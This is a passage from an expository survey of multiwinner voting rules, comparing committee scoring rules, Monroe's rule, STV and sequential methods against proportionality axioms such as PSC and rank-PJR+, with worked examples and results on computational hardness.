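*Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots* (2026) treats SNTV's solid coalitions property as a form of proportional representation and Bloc's fixed-majority property as winner-takes-all. With three or more seats, no rule can satisfy both. Suppose there are three seats, 51 of 100 voters rank the same three candidates on top, and the other 49 rank a fourth candidate, d, first. The fixed-majority property gives all three seats to the 51 voters' candidates, while the solid coalitions property requires that d get one.

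### How many points second place may earn

Whether a separable rule has the consensus committee property depends on the ratio of first-place to second-place points, after subtracting the last-place points from every position so that last place earns nothing. This subtraction changes no result. Elkind and colleagues show that the rule has the property if the committee size k is below this ratio and there are enough voters, and fails it if k is equal or greater.

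A member of the consensus committee is sure of about n/k first places and might be last on every other ballot, while a candidate outside the committee might be second on all n ballots. If first place earns γ(1) points and second place γ(2), the member scores about nγ(1)/k and the outsider nγ(2). The member is therefore sure to outscore the outsider only if γ(1)/γ(2) is greater than k. The condition about the number of voters allows for rounding, since n/k may not be a whole number.

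With Borda points, the ratio of first-place to second-place points is (m − 1)/(m − 2), which is never more than 2 when there are at least three candidates. k-Borda therefore fails for every committee of two or more. With five candidates, cubed Borda points have a ratio of 64/27, or about 2.4, so they pass for two seats with 13 or more voters but fail for three seats. SNTV gives no points for second place and passes for every k. Bloc fails when k is at least 2 because it gives first and second place equal points.

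A points list that gives first place m times as many points as second could also pass for every k, but such a rule is close to SNTV. So a department may like separable rules because its list can grow without dropping anyone, but it has to choose between rewarding broad support and protecting groups with different favourites.

### Does any committee scoring rule satisfy PSC in full?

SNTV protects a group that agrees on one favourite, but not a group that spreads its first places over several candidates. Suppose twelve voters elect two of six candidates, a₁, a₂, a₃, x, y and u. Six voters put the three a's on top, then x and y, then u. The other six put x and y on top, then u, then the a's. Within each group of voters, each a holds each of the a's three places equally often, and x and y split their two places evenly. The first six voters meet the Hare quota, so PSC requires one of the a's.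 But SNTV elects x and y, because they have three first places each and the a's have two each.

No weakly separable rule avoids this. The first six voters rank a₁ first to third and x fourth or fifth, and the other six rank x first or second and a₁ fourth to sixth. The average score x gets from first and second place is at least the average a₁ gets from first to third, because a₁'s average also includes third place. Likewise, x's average from fourth and fifth place is at least a₁'s average from fourth to sixth. So x scores at least as many points as a₁, whatever list of points the rule uses. The same is true of y, so {x, y} wins or ties.

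Representation-focused rules, which count only each voter's best committee member, also fail PSC. If all voters submit the same ranking, PSC requires the committee to be the top k candidates, but under these rules any committee that contains the top candidate can win.

According to *New fairness criteria for truncated ballots in multi-winner ranked-choice elections* (2024), Chamberlin–Courant fails PSC for every quota. Suppose there are 100 voters, 101 candidates and two seats. Ninety-eight voters rank c first and y second. Of the other two voters, one ranks y first and the other ranks z first. Both rank c last and each other's favourite second to last, and they rank the remaining 98 candidates in opposite orders. The committee {y, z} scores 9,902 points, and no committee with c scores more than 9,901. The rule leaves out c, whom 98 per cent of voters rank first, because having y instead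 lowers the score from each of those voters by only one point.

These arguments do not cover rules under which a committee's score depends on how highly each voter ranks both their favourite member and the other members. Aziz and colleagues state that Chamberlin–Courant, Monroe's rule and various scoring rules fail PSC, but no published theorem appears to cover all committee scoring rules. For two seats, a direct argument shows that every committee scoring rule fails PSC once there are enough candidates.

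Suppose half the voters rank a large set A on top, in every possible order equally often, with x and y just below it. The other half rank A at the bottom. PSC requires electing a member of A. For the first half, this means replacing a committee ranked just below A with one whose best member is usually somewhere in the middle of A. If A is repeatedly made many times larger, points can't fall noticeably at every step, because the total drop between the top of a ballot and its middle is limited. So for some size of A, the first half gains almost nothing from electing a member of A.

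The other half can lose a fixed share of that distance if x or y gives up a seat. If the rule gives much weight to a second good member, let all these voters rank x and y in the top two places. If it mainly counts the best member, let half of them rank x first and y just above A, and the rest do the reverse, with the remaining candidates spread evenly in between. In both cases {x, y} beats every committee with a member of A. (If the points don't fall at all over the upper half of a ballot, the rule can leave out a candidate whom half the voters rank first.)

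This argument means that no formula can satisfy PSC for every number of candidates. But it needs far more candidates than any real election has, so it does not rule out a scoring function that satisfies PSC for, say, four candidates and two seats.

### Giving each member the same number of voters

The Chamberlin–Courant rule lets one member represent almost everyone. Burt Monroe's 1995 rule assigns each of the k members n/k of the n voters, rounded up or down, and elects the committee whose best assignment earns the most Borda points.

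In Thiele's election, suppose the 80 voters of the larger party rank its candidates a₁ to a₅ in order and then b₁ to b₅, while the other 20 rank b₁ to b₅ first and then a₁ to a₅. Under Chamberlin–Courant, all committees that include a₁ and b₁ tie, because each contains every voter's first choice. The larger party could therefore win four of the five seats or only one.

Under Monroe's rule each member represents 20 voters, so a₁ can represent only a quarter of the larger party's voters. The committee {a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄, b₁} earns 20 × (9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 9) = 780 points. Replacing a₄ with b₂ lowers the total to 720, because a candidate from the smaller party then represents 20 of the larger party's voters. Giving all five seats to the larger party lowers it to 600. Requiring each member to represent the same number of voters produces the proportional result without any information about parties.

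Balancing has drawbacks besides the violations of dominance and consistency described earlier. Elkind and colleagues point out that rounding the number of voters per member can affect the result. With three voters and two seats, one member represents two voters and the other represents one. If every ballot is counted twice, each member represents three, and a different committee can win.

### Proportional to the top t places

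Thiele's proportional weights, the harmonic sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, also divide the seats four to one. If a party's v voters approve exactly its candidates and it already has s seats, one more seat raises the total score by v/(s + 1). Giving each seat in turn to the party with the largest v/(s + 1) therefore produces the highest-scoring committee. This is the D'Hondt method, which many parliaments use. Lackner and Skowron find that approval rules whose scores lie too far from the harmonic ones violate lower quota, which guarantees a party at least its exact share of the seats rounded down.

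The weights also protect groups of voters that are not parties. Under top-t proportional approval, a committee cannot win if more than ℓ × n/(k+1) voters rank an unelected candidate c in their top t and each of these voters has fewer than ℓ committee members in their top t.

Adding c would raise the score from each of these voters by at least 1/ℓ, so the total would rise by more than n/(k+1). One of the k + 1 members must then leave. If a voter has j members in their top t, removing any one of those j lowers the score from that voter by 1/j, so the voter's possible losses add up to 1. Over all voters the possible losses add up to at most n, so there is a member whose removal lowers the total by at most n/(k+1). Replacing that member with c therefore raises the score.

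*Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (Brill and Peters, 2023) calls this guarantee EJR+ when it uses the Hare quota, and observes that harmonic weights provide it on approval ballots. *Justified Representation* (2025) reports a closely related result for the Droop quota.

On ranked ballots, the guarantee depends on t. The rule is SNTV when t = 1, and all committees tie when t = m. In the twelve-voter election with t = 2, the rule counts the five voters who rank a first as represented by c, their second choice, so it can leave a out.

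A solid coalition that supports many candidates can also go unrepresented. Suppose ten voters rank the same five candidates, the a's, on top in rotating order, and ten others have x and y in their top two. With two seats and t = 2, {x, y} scores 15. Each a is in the top two of only four voters, so a committee of an a and x scores 4 + 10 = 14. {x, y} wins, even though PSC requires at least one of the a's. Setting t to 5 could get this coalition a seat, but the rule would then ignore differences among the top five places, which matter to smaller coalitions.

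### Party scores and party seats

Solid coalitions large enough to claim a seat under PSC are also rare in Scottish local elections, according to *Proportional Representation in Practice* (Bardal, Brill and colleagues, 2025). Boratyn and Stolicki avoid relying on such coalitions by assigning each candidate to a party in advance. Their February 2026 study compares each party's share of seats with its candidates' share of all the points voters give. A rule is allocation proportional in an election if the two shares are equal for every party.

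In one example, parties A and B each have two candidates, and ten voters elect three of the four. A's candidates have 34 Borda points in total and B's have 26, so A's share of the points is 57 per cent. k-Borda gives A two of the three seats, or 67 per cent. The two shares usually can't match exactly with so few seats, so the study measures the gap between them.

The experiments used between 3 and 10 parties and between 1 and 24 seats per district, with 256 simulated elections for each combination. Each election had enough districts to fill at least 128 seats. Each district had 1,024 voters, and each party ran as many candidates there as the district had seats. In the two main models, parties, candidates and voters are points on a line or in a plane. Candidates lie near their party, and voters rank them by distance. Voters in the same district resemble one another.

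| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Top-k proportional approval | usually the smallest gap, with no significant bias; improves as committees grow |
| SNTV | good up to a certain committee size, then favours smaller parties |
| Chamberlin–Courant | close to the best with many parties; can become much worse in large committees |
| HarmonicBorda (q = 1) | varies; with few parties it can do worse than Bloc |
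| Bloc | favours large parties, less than k-Borda does |
| k-Borda | usually the largest gap; favours large parties at every committee size |

The paper is inconsistent about Chamberlin–Courant in large committees. Its introduction reports a bias towards small parties, while its discussion describes seats becoming concentrated in fewer parties.

The rules are also hard to compare because each has its own measure of a party's strength. Under SNTV, a party's share of points is its share of first places. Under Borda, voters also give points to parties they oppose. If 80 per cent of voters rank all five candidates of one party above all five of another, and the rest do the reverse, the first party receives only 67 per cent of the Borda points. Four seats out of five would match its support among voters but count as too many in this study. Part of k-Borda's measured bias may therefore come from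 the way strength is measured. The comparison between SNTV and top-k proportional approval is more reliable, since both rules' measures give this party 80 per cent.

### When a coalition is almost solid

PSC can lose its force because of a single misplaced candidate. If a voter agrees with a coalition about its five candidates but ranks an outsider third, the voter no longer belongs to it. The economist Nicolaus Tideman objected that such nearly solid support "counts for nothing". Brill and Peters illustrate the objection with four voters, six candidates and two seats:

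- Voter 1: a, b, c, d, e, f.
- Voter 2: e, b, c, d, f, a.
- Voter 3: d, c, b, f, a, e.
- Voter 4: f, c, b, e, a, d.

Two voters make a Hare quota, but no two of them form a solid coalition that restricts the choice, so PSC allows every committee, including {d, f}. That committee gives voters 3 and 4 their first choices. Voters 1 and 2 both rank b second, but neither ranks d or f above fourth.

Brill and Peters propose an axiom called rank-PJR+ to rule this out. A committee violates it if, for some r and ℓ, a group of at least ℓ × n/k voters all rank the same unelected candidate in their top r, but their top r choices together include fewer than ℓ committee members. The committee {d, f} violates the axiom with candidate b, r = 2 and ℓ = 1. The voters in the group only have to share one unelected candidate in their top r, and can disagree about everyone else.

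Five committees pass in this election: {b, c}, {b, d}, {b, f}, {a, c} and {c, e}. These are exactly the committees that tie under Chamberlin–Courant, with 16 points each. k-Borda and Bloc elect {b, c}, which also passes. Candidates a, d, e and f have one first place each, so {d, f}, which fails, is among the winners under SNTV. STV can also elect {d, f}, even though STV satisfies PSC.

Rank-PJR+ implies PSC. The voters in a solid coalition all rank the same set of r candidates in their top r places. If one of those candidates is missing from the committee, rank-PJR+ requires the committee to include at least ℓ members of the set. So the committee scoring rules that do well in the four-voter election still fail in other elections.

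The expanding approvals rule of Haris Aziz and Barton Lee always finds a committee that satisfies rank-PJR+. With n voters and k seats, each voter starts with a weight of k/n. The rule moves down the ballots one rank at a time and elects a candidate whenever the voters who rank that candidate at or above the current rank have a combined remaining weight of at least 1. It then deducts a total of 1 from those voters' weights. In simulations with 100 voters and 50 candidates, Brill and Peters found that randomly chosen committees satisfied rank-PJR+ far less often than they satisfied PSC.

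They also show that a natural strengthening, which requires at least one voter in the group to have ℓ committee members in their top r, cannot always be satisfied. With two seats and two voters whose ballots are a, b, c, d and d, b, c, a, it requires both a and d at r = 1, which fills both seats. At r = 3 it also requires b or c, since both voters have b and c in their top three and together deserve two seats.

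Brill and Peters build rank-PJR+ by applying an approval axiom, PJR+, to each voter's top r candidates, for every r. *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) gives another reason to prefer PJR+ to the older axiom it strengthens. A committee that satisfies PJR+ still satisfies it after a voter approves one more of its members, whereas the same change can make a committee violate the older axiom.

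### Proportionality and candidate monotonicity

Every committee scoring rule satisfies candidate monotonicity, so a winning candidate who rises on one ballot still belongs to some winning committee. STV and the expanding approvals rule satisfy PSC but fail candidate monotonicity. Nobody knows whether any rule that always returns a single committee can satisfy both. Peters (2024) lists this question as open in *Candidate Monotonicity and Proportionality for Lotteries and Non-Resolute Rules*, and Douglas Woodall described a closely related one as a major unsolved problem in 1997. Committee monotonicity is compatible with PSC, since the Solid Coalition Refinement rule of Aziz and colleagues satisfies both.

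Peters proves two partial results. One concerns the rule that returns every committee satisfying PSC. If a candidate belongs to one of these committees and then rises on a ballot, the candidate still belongs to at least one. The proof builds a new committee by meeting the coalitions' claims in turn. Claims that don't involve the changed ballot stay the same, and the risen candidate can meet the first new claim. The guarantee is weak because the rule may return almost every committee and leave the real choice to a tie-break.

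The other result uses a lottery. The method treats each candidate as a cake. All voters eat at the same speed, starting with their first choice and moving down their ballot to the next available candidate when one is finished. They stop after eating k cakes in total, and the share eaten of each candidate is that candidate's probability of election. Moving a candidate up a ballot never reduces the share eaten, so it never lowers that probability. A solid coalition of ℓ × n/k voters eats ℓ cakes in total, all from the set of candidates it ranks above the rest unless that set runs out. Peters shows how to draw whole committees so that candidates have these election probabilities and every possible result satisfies PSC with the Hare quota.

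In the twelve-voter election with two seats, each voter eats 1/6 of a cake. The five supporters of a eat 5/6 of a, the four supporters of b eat 2/3 of b, and the three supporters of d eat 1/2 of d. The lottery then elects {a, b} with probability 1/2, {a, d} with probability 1/3 and {b, d} with probability 1/6. It never elects c, although nine ballots rank c second and c has the highest Borda score. In the four-voter election of Brill and Peters, the lottery elects a, d, e and f with probability 1/2 each and never elects b or c, so every committee it can draw violates rank-PJR+.

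## What changes when members are chosen one at a time?

STV and the expanding approvals rule both satisfy PSC, which guarantees a proportional share of the seats to any large enough group of voters who rank the same candidates on top. Both rules fill the seats one at a time instead of comparing whole committees, so each choice depends on the ones before it. Other sequential methods began as fast substitutes for particular committee scoring rules but turned out to behave quite differently from them.

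### Quotas, transfers and eliminations

The form of STV that fills several seats is at least as old as 1819. According to Aziz and colleagues, Australia, Ireland and Malta use it to elect national legislatures, and New Zealand, Scotland and Northern Ireland use it for local government. A candidate needs a quota of votes to win a seat. The usual quota is n/(k + 1) rounded down, plus one. The count repeats the following steps until it has filled every seat:

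- If a candidate has at least a quota of first places, that candidate wins a seat. A quota of the winner's ballots leaves the count, and any surplus ballots pass to their next choice.
- If nobody has a quota, the candidate with the fewest first places drops out, and that candidate's ballots pass to their next choice.

In the twelve-voter election used earlier, five voters rank the candidates a, c, d, e, b; four rank them b, c, d, e, a; and three rank them d, e, c, b, a. With two seats, the quota is 5. Candidate a has exactly five first places and wins a seat with no surplus. Of the others, b has four first places, d has three, and c and e have none. STV eliminates c, then e, then d. The three ballots for d list e and c next, but both are already out, so the ballots pass to b, who wins the second seat with seven votes.

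The result, {a, b}, is the same as under SNTV. Candidate c goes out early because nobody ranks c first.

When a winner has a surplus, officials have to decide which ballots to transfer, since supporters of the same candidate may have different second choices. Some versions of STV transfer all of the winner's ballots at a reduced value. If 11 voters support a candidate and the quota is 9, each ballot counts as 2/11 of a vote after the transfer.

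### Greedy Chamberlin–Courant

Tyler Lu and Craig Boutilier proposed Greedy Chamberlin–Courant in 2011 as a fast approximation to the Chamberlin–Courant rule. It starts with an empty committee and repeatedly adds the candidate who raises the Chamberlin–Courant score the most. The first member is therefore the candidate with the highest Borda score.

In the twelve-voter election, the rule first chooses c, which scores 33 points. The score would then rise to 38 with a, 37 with b, 39 with d or 36 with e, so the rule adds d. The best two-member committee, {a, d}, scores 40, but the rule can't choose it after choosing c. If there is a third seat, the rule adds a, which brings the score to 44, while {a, b, d} would give every voter their first choice and score 48.

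The rule ranks the candidates in the order in which it adds them, but Elkind and colleagues note that, unlike the separable rules, it doesn't give each candidate a fixed score. For example, suppose four voters rank five candidates in the order a, b, c, d, e and four rank them b, a, c, d, e. One voter ranks them c, d, e, a, b, and another c, d, e, b, a. Candidates a and b tie for first place on the committee. If they tied on a fixed score, {a, b} would be a winning pair. But whichever of them joins first, c joins next, because the other would add little for voters who already have their first or second choice.

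### Greedy-Monroe

Piotr Skowron, Piotr Faliszewski and Arkadii Slinko published a similar approximation to Monroe's rule, called Greedy-Monroe, in 2015. At each step, it chooses the candidate and the group of n/k (rounded up or down) unrepresented voters for which the group gives the candidate the most Borda points. Later steps exclude those voters.

With twelve voters and two seats, each group has six members. Candidate a can get 20 points from a group of six, more than any other candidate, so a wins the first seat. This group consists of a's five supporters and one of the seven voters who rank a last. The remaining six voters give the second seat to d if that sixth member is one of b's supporters, or to b if it is one of d's. The rule therefore returns both {a, d} and {a, b}. Both earn 38 points, the highest total possible under Monroe's own rule in this election.

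### What the sequential rules keep and lose

The table compares these methods with three committee scoring rules and with Monroe's rule. Homogeneity means that copying every ballot the same number of times doesn't change the result. The last two columns show the weaker proportionality tests from earlier. One requires a seat for any candidate whom at least n/k voters rank first. The other requires that if k candidates share all the first places equally, those k are elected.

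| Rule | Consistency | Homogeneity | Candidate monotonicity | Committee monotonicity | Solid coalitions | Consensus committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Borda | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| SNTV | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chamberlin–Courant | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Greedy Chamberlin–Courant | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Monroe | no | if k divides n | no | no | no | yes |
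| Greedy-Monroe | no | if k divides n, with suitable tie-breaking | no | no | yes | yes |
| STV | no | with an exact quota and fractional votes | no | no | yes | yes |

Elkind and colleagues prove the last two entries for STV when there are at least k(k + 1) voters. With that many voters, the rounded quota is at most n/k.

Consistency fails because merging two electorates can change the first choice and therefore the later ones. Suppose three voters rank four candidates a, c, d, b and one ranks them b, c, d, a. Greedy Chamberlin–Courant picks a first and then b. In a second electorate, one voter has the first ranking and three have the second, so the rule picks b first and then a. Both electorates elect {a, b}, but when they merge, c has 16 Borda points and a and b have 12 each. The rule then picks c first, so it cannot elect {a, b}.

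STV and Greedy-Monroe can fail homogeneity because of rounding. For two seats, STV's quota is 2 of 3 votes, or two-thirds, but 1,001 of 3,000 votes, or about one-third. Greedy-Monroe can fail even when every group has the same size, because copying the ballots creates new ways to break ties over which voters join a group.

Under all three sequential methods, moving up a ballot can make a candidate lose. This can happen under STV even with only one seat. Suppose six voters rank the candidates a, b, c; five rank them c, a, b; four rank them b, c, a; and two rank them b, a, c. Candidate c drops out, and a beats b by 11 to 6. If the last two voters move a to the top, b drops out instead, and c beats a by 9 to 8.

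Under Greedy Chamberlin–Courant, a candidate can lose its place in a winning committee by overtaking the candidate it would have won with. Suppose six voters fill two seats from four candidates. Three voters rank them a, b, c, d, and the other three rank them b, c, d, a; c, b, d, a; and d, a, c, b. Candidates a and b tie for the first seat with 11 Borda points each. If a gets it, b and c tie for the second, so both {a, b} and {a, c} can win. If the last voter now moves c above a, a drops to 10 points and b gets the first seat. Candidate a gets the second, and c no longer belongs to any winning committee.

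Monroe's rule and Greedy-Monroe fail for a different reason. Take six voters and two seats, with the ballots

- a, c, d, b
- c, a, d, b
- b, d, c, a
- d, b, a, c
- d, a, c, b
- b, c, d, a.

Both rules return {a, b} and {c, d}. In {a, b}, the fourth voter's representative is b, because a already represents three others. If this voter moves a above b, b falls one place in the voter's ranking, and {a, b} loses to {c, d}. Committee scoring rules avoid this because each voter can switch to whichever member they like best.

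### A good approximation can be a bad rule

Greedy Chamberlin–Courant is committee monotone because no step depends on k, so filling one more seat just takes one more step. The same independence from k makes it fail the consensus committee test. In the two-voter election used earlier, with the ballots a, c, d, b and b, c, d, a, the test requires {a, b}, which contains each voter's first choice. The rule instead starts with the Borda winner, c.

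The rule scores a candidate partly by the rankings of voters whom that candidate will not end up representing. Elkind and colleagues call this a major deficiency in a rule meant to approximate Chamberlin–Courant. The rule could avoid it only if each choice depended on how many members were still to be added, and then it would no longer be committee monotone.

Greedy-Monroe takes k into account from the start, because k determines the size of the groups. In the two-voter election, each group has one voter, so the rule elects a and b. It also guarantees a seat to any candidate c whom at least n/k voters rank first. A group that unanimously ranks a candidate first gives the highest possible score, so Greedy-Monroe elects all such candidates before any others. Each voter ranks only one candidate first, so none of c's supporters has been assigned to another candidate before c is elected.

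Monroe's rule can leave out such a candidate if that raises the total score, as it does with d in the nine-voter election described earlier. Greedy-Monroe elects d first, which results in a lower total score.

For this reason, Elkind and colleagues consider Greedy-Monroe more attractive than the rule it was designed to approximate, and recommend treating it as a voting rule in its own right. The case is not overwhelming, because it depends on the solid coalitions property, which they describe as desirable but not crucial, and because Greedy-Monroe needs careful tie-breaking to be homogeneous. They also suggest replacing Greedy Chamberlin–Courant with a version of Greedy-Monroe that chooses the group size at each step.

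### Proportional committees that can grow

None of the rules in the table combines committee monotonicity with full PSC. The expanding approvals rule and Michael Dummett's Quota Borda System satisfy PSC but are not committee monotone. Like STV, they depend on a quota that changes with k. It was an open question whether any rule could have both properties until Aziz and colleagues found two ways to achieve them together.

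The simpler way is to use an existing PSC rule to eliminate candidates one at a time. The rule first chooses m − 1 of the m candidates. The method then deletes the loser from every ballot and applies the rule again to choose m − 2 of those who remain, continuing until k candidates are left. Each committee is contained in the one before, so the method is committee monotone.

The method also preserves PSC. Suppose a coalition is entitled to two of its five candidates. The method can discard three of them without violating PSC. The coalition then solidly supports the remaining two and is still large enough to claim both seats, so the base rule, which satisfies PSC, must keep them.

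Running a rule backwards can make it satisfy PSC when the original does not. Under Ordered Phragmén, voters "eat" their favourite remaining candidate at equal speed, and candidates join the committee in the order in which voters finish them. Suppose six voters are filling three seats. One ranks a first and b second, another ranks b first and a second, and the other four rank d, e and f on top in that order. The four finish d, e and f before either of the other two finishes a candidate alone, so a and b both lose, although their two supporters are a third of the electorate. When the method runs backwards, it first discards a or b, and the two voters then both support the one that remains. However, the backward version is no longer candidate monotone, as Ordered Phragmén is.

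### The Solid Coalition Refinement rule

Working backwards is slow if there are many candidates and few seats. Aziz and colleagues therefore designed the Solid Coalition Refinement rule, which builds the committee from the top. It adapts the D'Hondt method, which gives each seat in turn to the party with the largest v/(s + 1), where v is the party's votes and s is the number of seats it has so far.

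Ranked ballots don't name parties, so the rule treats sets of candidates as parties. A set's votes are the voters who rank all its members above everyone else, and its seats are its members already on the committee. The rule fills each seat as follows:

1. Of all the sets that still have an unelected member, leaving out the set of all candidates, it takes the one with the largest v/(s + 1).
2. If that set has more than one unelected member, the rule makes the same comparison among the smaller sets inside it.
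3. It repeats this until only one unelected candidate is left, who gets the seat.

In the twelve-voter election, seven voters rank a last, so the set {b, c, d, e} has seven votes. No other set has more than five. The table shows the first four seats.

| Seat | Largest v/(s + 1) | Smaller set chosen | Elected | Largest v/(s + 1) afterwards | n/(k + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {b, c, d, e}: 7 | {b}: 4 | b | 5 | 6 |
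| 2 | {a}: 5 | none needed | a | 3.5 | 4 |
| 3 | {b, c, d, e}: 3.5 | {d}: 3 | d | 2.5 | 3 |
| 4 | {a, c}: 2.5 | none needed | c | 1.75 | 2.4 |

Some sets tie along the way. For the second seat, for example, {a}, {a, c} and two larger sets all have five votes, but each leads to choosing a.

The last two columns show why the result is proportional. A committee satisfies PSC exactly when no set with an unelected member has v/(s + 1) greater than n/(k + 1). After each seat in the table is filled, the largest v/(s + 1) among such sets is below n/(k + 1).

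Aziz and colleagues prove that this always happens by imagining that each voter has a budget of 1 and each elected candidate costs n/(k + 1). They show how to divide the costs so that members of an underrepresented coalition pay only for their own candidates. If a coalition entitled to ℓ seats had fewer, its members would have more than n/(k + 1) left over. But this is impossible, because all the voters together have exactly n/(k + 1) left after k purchases.

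The order of the winners is less appealing than the guarantee. Candidate b gets the first seat but would lose to c, d and e head-to-head, by 8 votes to 4 each time. Candidate c, who would beat every other candidate head-to-head, comes fourth. Running STV backwards produces the same order. Neither PSC nor committee monotonicity requires this order, since electing c, a, b and d in that order would also satisfy PSC at every size. So a department that wants both properties but cares about the quality of a very short list might look for a different rule.

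Not using a quota also helps when voters rank only some of the candidates. If voters who rank none of the winners stay at home, the result should stay the same. STV and the expanding approvals rule can violate this condition because fewer voters mean a lower quota. The Solid Coalition Refinement rule satisfies both this condition and PSC, which disproves a conjecture by Graham-Squire and colleagues that no rule could.

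### Fairness that a growing list cannot provide

Aziz and colleagues also show that committee monotonicity is incompatible with rank-JR, a condition weaker than rank-PJR+. Rank-JR requires that whenever at least n/k voters all rank the same candidate among their top r choices, at least one of those voters has a committee member in their top r.

An example with four voters shows the conflict. Each has a different favourite among a, b, c and d, and all four rank x second. With four seats, each voter is a quarter of the electorate, so taking r = 1 requires electing all four favourites, which leaves no seat for x.

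With two seats, x must win. If x lost, at least two voters would not have their favourite on the committee. Those two make up half the electorate and both rank x second, but neither would have a committee member in their top two. So x must be on the committee of two but not on the committee of four. Every stronger condition in the same family, including rank-PJR+, has the same problem.

PSC avoids the conflict because it doesn't require a seat for x. Voters share support for x, but no two of them have the same pair of candidates on top, so that support doesn't count under PSC. PSC therefore fits a growing list, but a committee can satisfy it while leaving out a strong compromise candidate.

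### When every prefix must be fair

A committee-monotone rule amounts to a ranking of the candidates, so requiring PSC at every size means that the top k names must form a proportional committee for every k. A website might use such a ranking to combine several lists of universities, such as one based on research and another on teaching.

Aziz and colleagues prove that such a ranking also stays fairly close to any ranking that many voters submit. Suppose 60 per cent of voters submit the same ranking of ten candidates, which contains 45 pairs of candidates. A ranking that satisfies PSC with the Droop quota can reverse at most 20 of those pairs. With the Hare quota, they prove a bound of 25.

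PSC still requires a coalition to agree perfectly about which candidates belong on top. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) relaxes this requirement with a condition called robust PSC, which applies to any group of voters large enough to claim ℓ seats and any set of candidates. The group's claim falls by one seat for each candidate outside the set whom at least one voter in the group ranks above some member of the set.

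For example, suppose 100 voters elect nine members, so the Droop quota is 10, and 55 voters favour the same eight candidates. Of these voters, 24 rank all eight on top, but the other 31 rank an outsider, x, third. Under PSC, the 24 can claim two of the eight candidates, and the 31 can claim three seats, one of which may go to x. Robust PSC treats all 55 as one group with a claim to five seats. It subtracts one seat because of x and guarantees the group at least four of its eight candidates.

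No rule could guarantee a smaller penalty. Suppose three voters elect two of three candidates and have the ballots a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Together the voters can claim two seats. If {a, b} wins, the committee contains one member of the set {b, c}, which has only one outsider, a. One member is exactly what robust PSC requires.

Under the penalty, a group entitled to a single seat loses its whole claim because of one outsider. Nicolaus Tideman's objection that nearly solid support counts for nothing therefore still applies to small groups. Micha and Kizilkaya prove that STV satisfies robust PSC, but STV can still elect {d, f} in the four-voter election used earlier to illustrate the objection.

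Running STV or Ordered Phragmén backwards gives a ranking that satisfies robust PSC at every committee size. The guarantee still holds if the organisers cut names from the bottom of the ranking and delete them from the ballots. Reversing every ballot and the final ranking turns the guarantee into a limit on how many candidates opposed by a group can appear together near the top.

The expanding approvals rule can fail robust PSC because, as a voter's list of approved candidates expands, it treats every candidate on the list equally. In one example from Micha and Kizilkaya, a voter ranks x first and c second. When the rule reaches second place, it spends this voter's money on c, and x's supporters then have too little left to elect x.

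Micha and Kizilkaya also tried a weaker form of rank-PJR+ for rankings, which compares the first r names only with each voter's top r choices. Some ranking always satisfies it, but it can conflict with PSC. In the four-voter election with the shared second choice x, the weaker form requires x to be one of the first two names, while PSC requires the first four to be a, b, c and d. This conflict doesn't arise for a committee of fixed size, where a modified expanding approvals rule that reserves money for coalitions still owed a seat satisfies both robust PSC and rank-PJR+.

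### What replaces consistency

Consistency is central to the characterisation of committee scoring rules, but Greedy Chamberlin–Courant and similar rules fail it. For approval ballots, Dong and Lederer found a substitute for consistency. They describe a committee-monotone rule by a generator function, which takes the ballots and a partial committee and returns the candidates that may join next. A rule is committee monotone exactly when it can be built from such a function.

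The axiom of consistent committee monotonicity applies consistency to each step, with the current committee W held fixed. If there are candidates that two separate electorates could each add next to W, the merged electorate must be able to add exactly those candidates, provided that it can reach W.

The earlier Greedy Chamberlin–Courant example uses ranked ballots, but it still shows why this is weaker than ordinary consistency. One electorate starts with a and the other with b, so they have no first choice in common, and the merged electorate can start with c. But if a already has a seat, both electorates add b, and so does the merged one.

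Dong and Lederer combine this axiom with anonymity, neutrality, continuity and the condition that every committee can be the sole winner. The rules that satisfy all five are those that repeatedly add the candidate who raises a total score the most. The points from each voter may depend only on how many candidates the voter approves, how many members the committee has, and how many of those members the voter approves.

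Two more axioms narrow this down to the sequential Thiele rules, the one-at-a-time versions of Thiele's methods. Independence of losers requires that a winning committee must still win if voters withdraw approval from losing candidates. This removes the dependence on how many candidates a voter approves. Committee separability removes the dependence on committee size. It requires that when two groups of voters approve entirely different candidates, the members each group contributes to the joint winning committee also form a winning committee for that group alone.

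Dong and Lederer then use clones, which are candidates with exactly the same supporters, to distinguish three sequential Thiele rules. Suppose candidate a already has a seat and some voters approve only a and its clone. Each of these voters gives the clone a full point under sequential approval voting, half a point under sequential proportional approval voting, and no points under sequential Chamberlin–Courant.

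Phragmén's sequential rule for approval ballots lies outside this classification. It is committee monotone and satisfies strong proportionality conditions, but its choice of candidates at each step does not satisfy the new form of consistency.

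## How hard is it to find the winning committee?

Greedy Chamberlin–Courant and similar methods exist because finding the highest-scoring committee can take far too long. Under a weakly separable rule, though, it is quick, because the organisers just add up each candidate's points, sort the totals and take the top k. With 100 voters and 100 candidates, this takes about 10,000 additions and one sort.

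Under most other committee scoring rules, a member's contribution to the score depends on the other members, so the obvious method is to score every possible committee. With 100 candidates and ten seats, there are 17,310,309,456,440 committees, and a computer that scored a million per second would need about 200 days.

### Why no shortcut is likely

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge range of problems for which researchers have sought them for decades without success. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

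Faliszewski and colleagues show that finding a winning committee is NP-hard under k-approval Chamberlin–Courant, which gives a committee one point for each voter who has at least one member in their top k. Their proof uses a covering problem already known to be NP-hard. Suppose we have 30 items and a list of three-item sets, with no item in more than three of them. The problem is to decide whether we can choose ten of the sets that together contain every item.

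This becomes an election with ten seats if each set is a candidate and each item is a voter. Each voter ranks the sets that contain their item first, then fills the rest of their top ten with dummy candidates who appear in no other voter's top ten. A committee scores 30 only if every voter has a member in their top ten. Each set is in the top ten of three voters and each dummy is in the top ten of only one, so ten members can score 30 only if they are ten sets that do not overlap. A fast method for finding the winning committee would therefore also solve covering problems of any size quickly.

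The Borda version is no easier. *Finding a Collective Set of Items* (Skowron, Faliszewski and Lang, 2014) shows that, for every fixed t, it is NP-hard to find a committee that maximizes the total Borda points voters give to their t favorite members. Chamberlin–Courant is the case t = 1.

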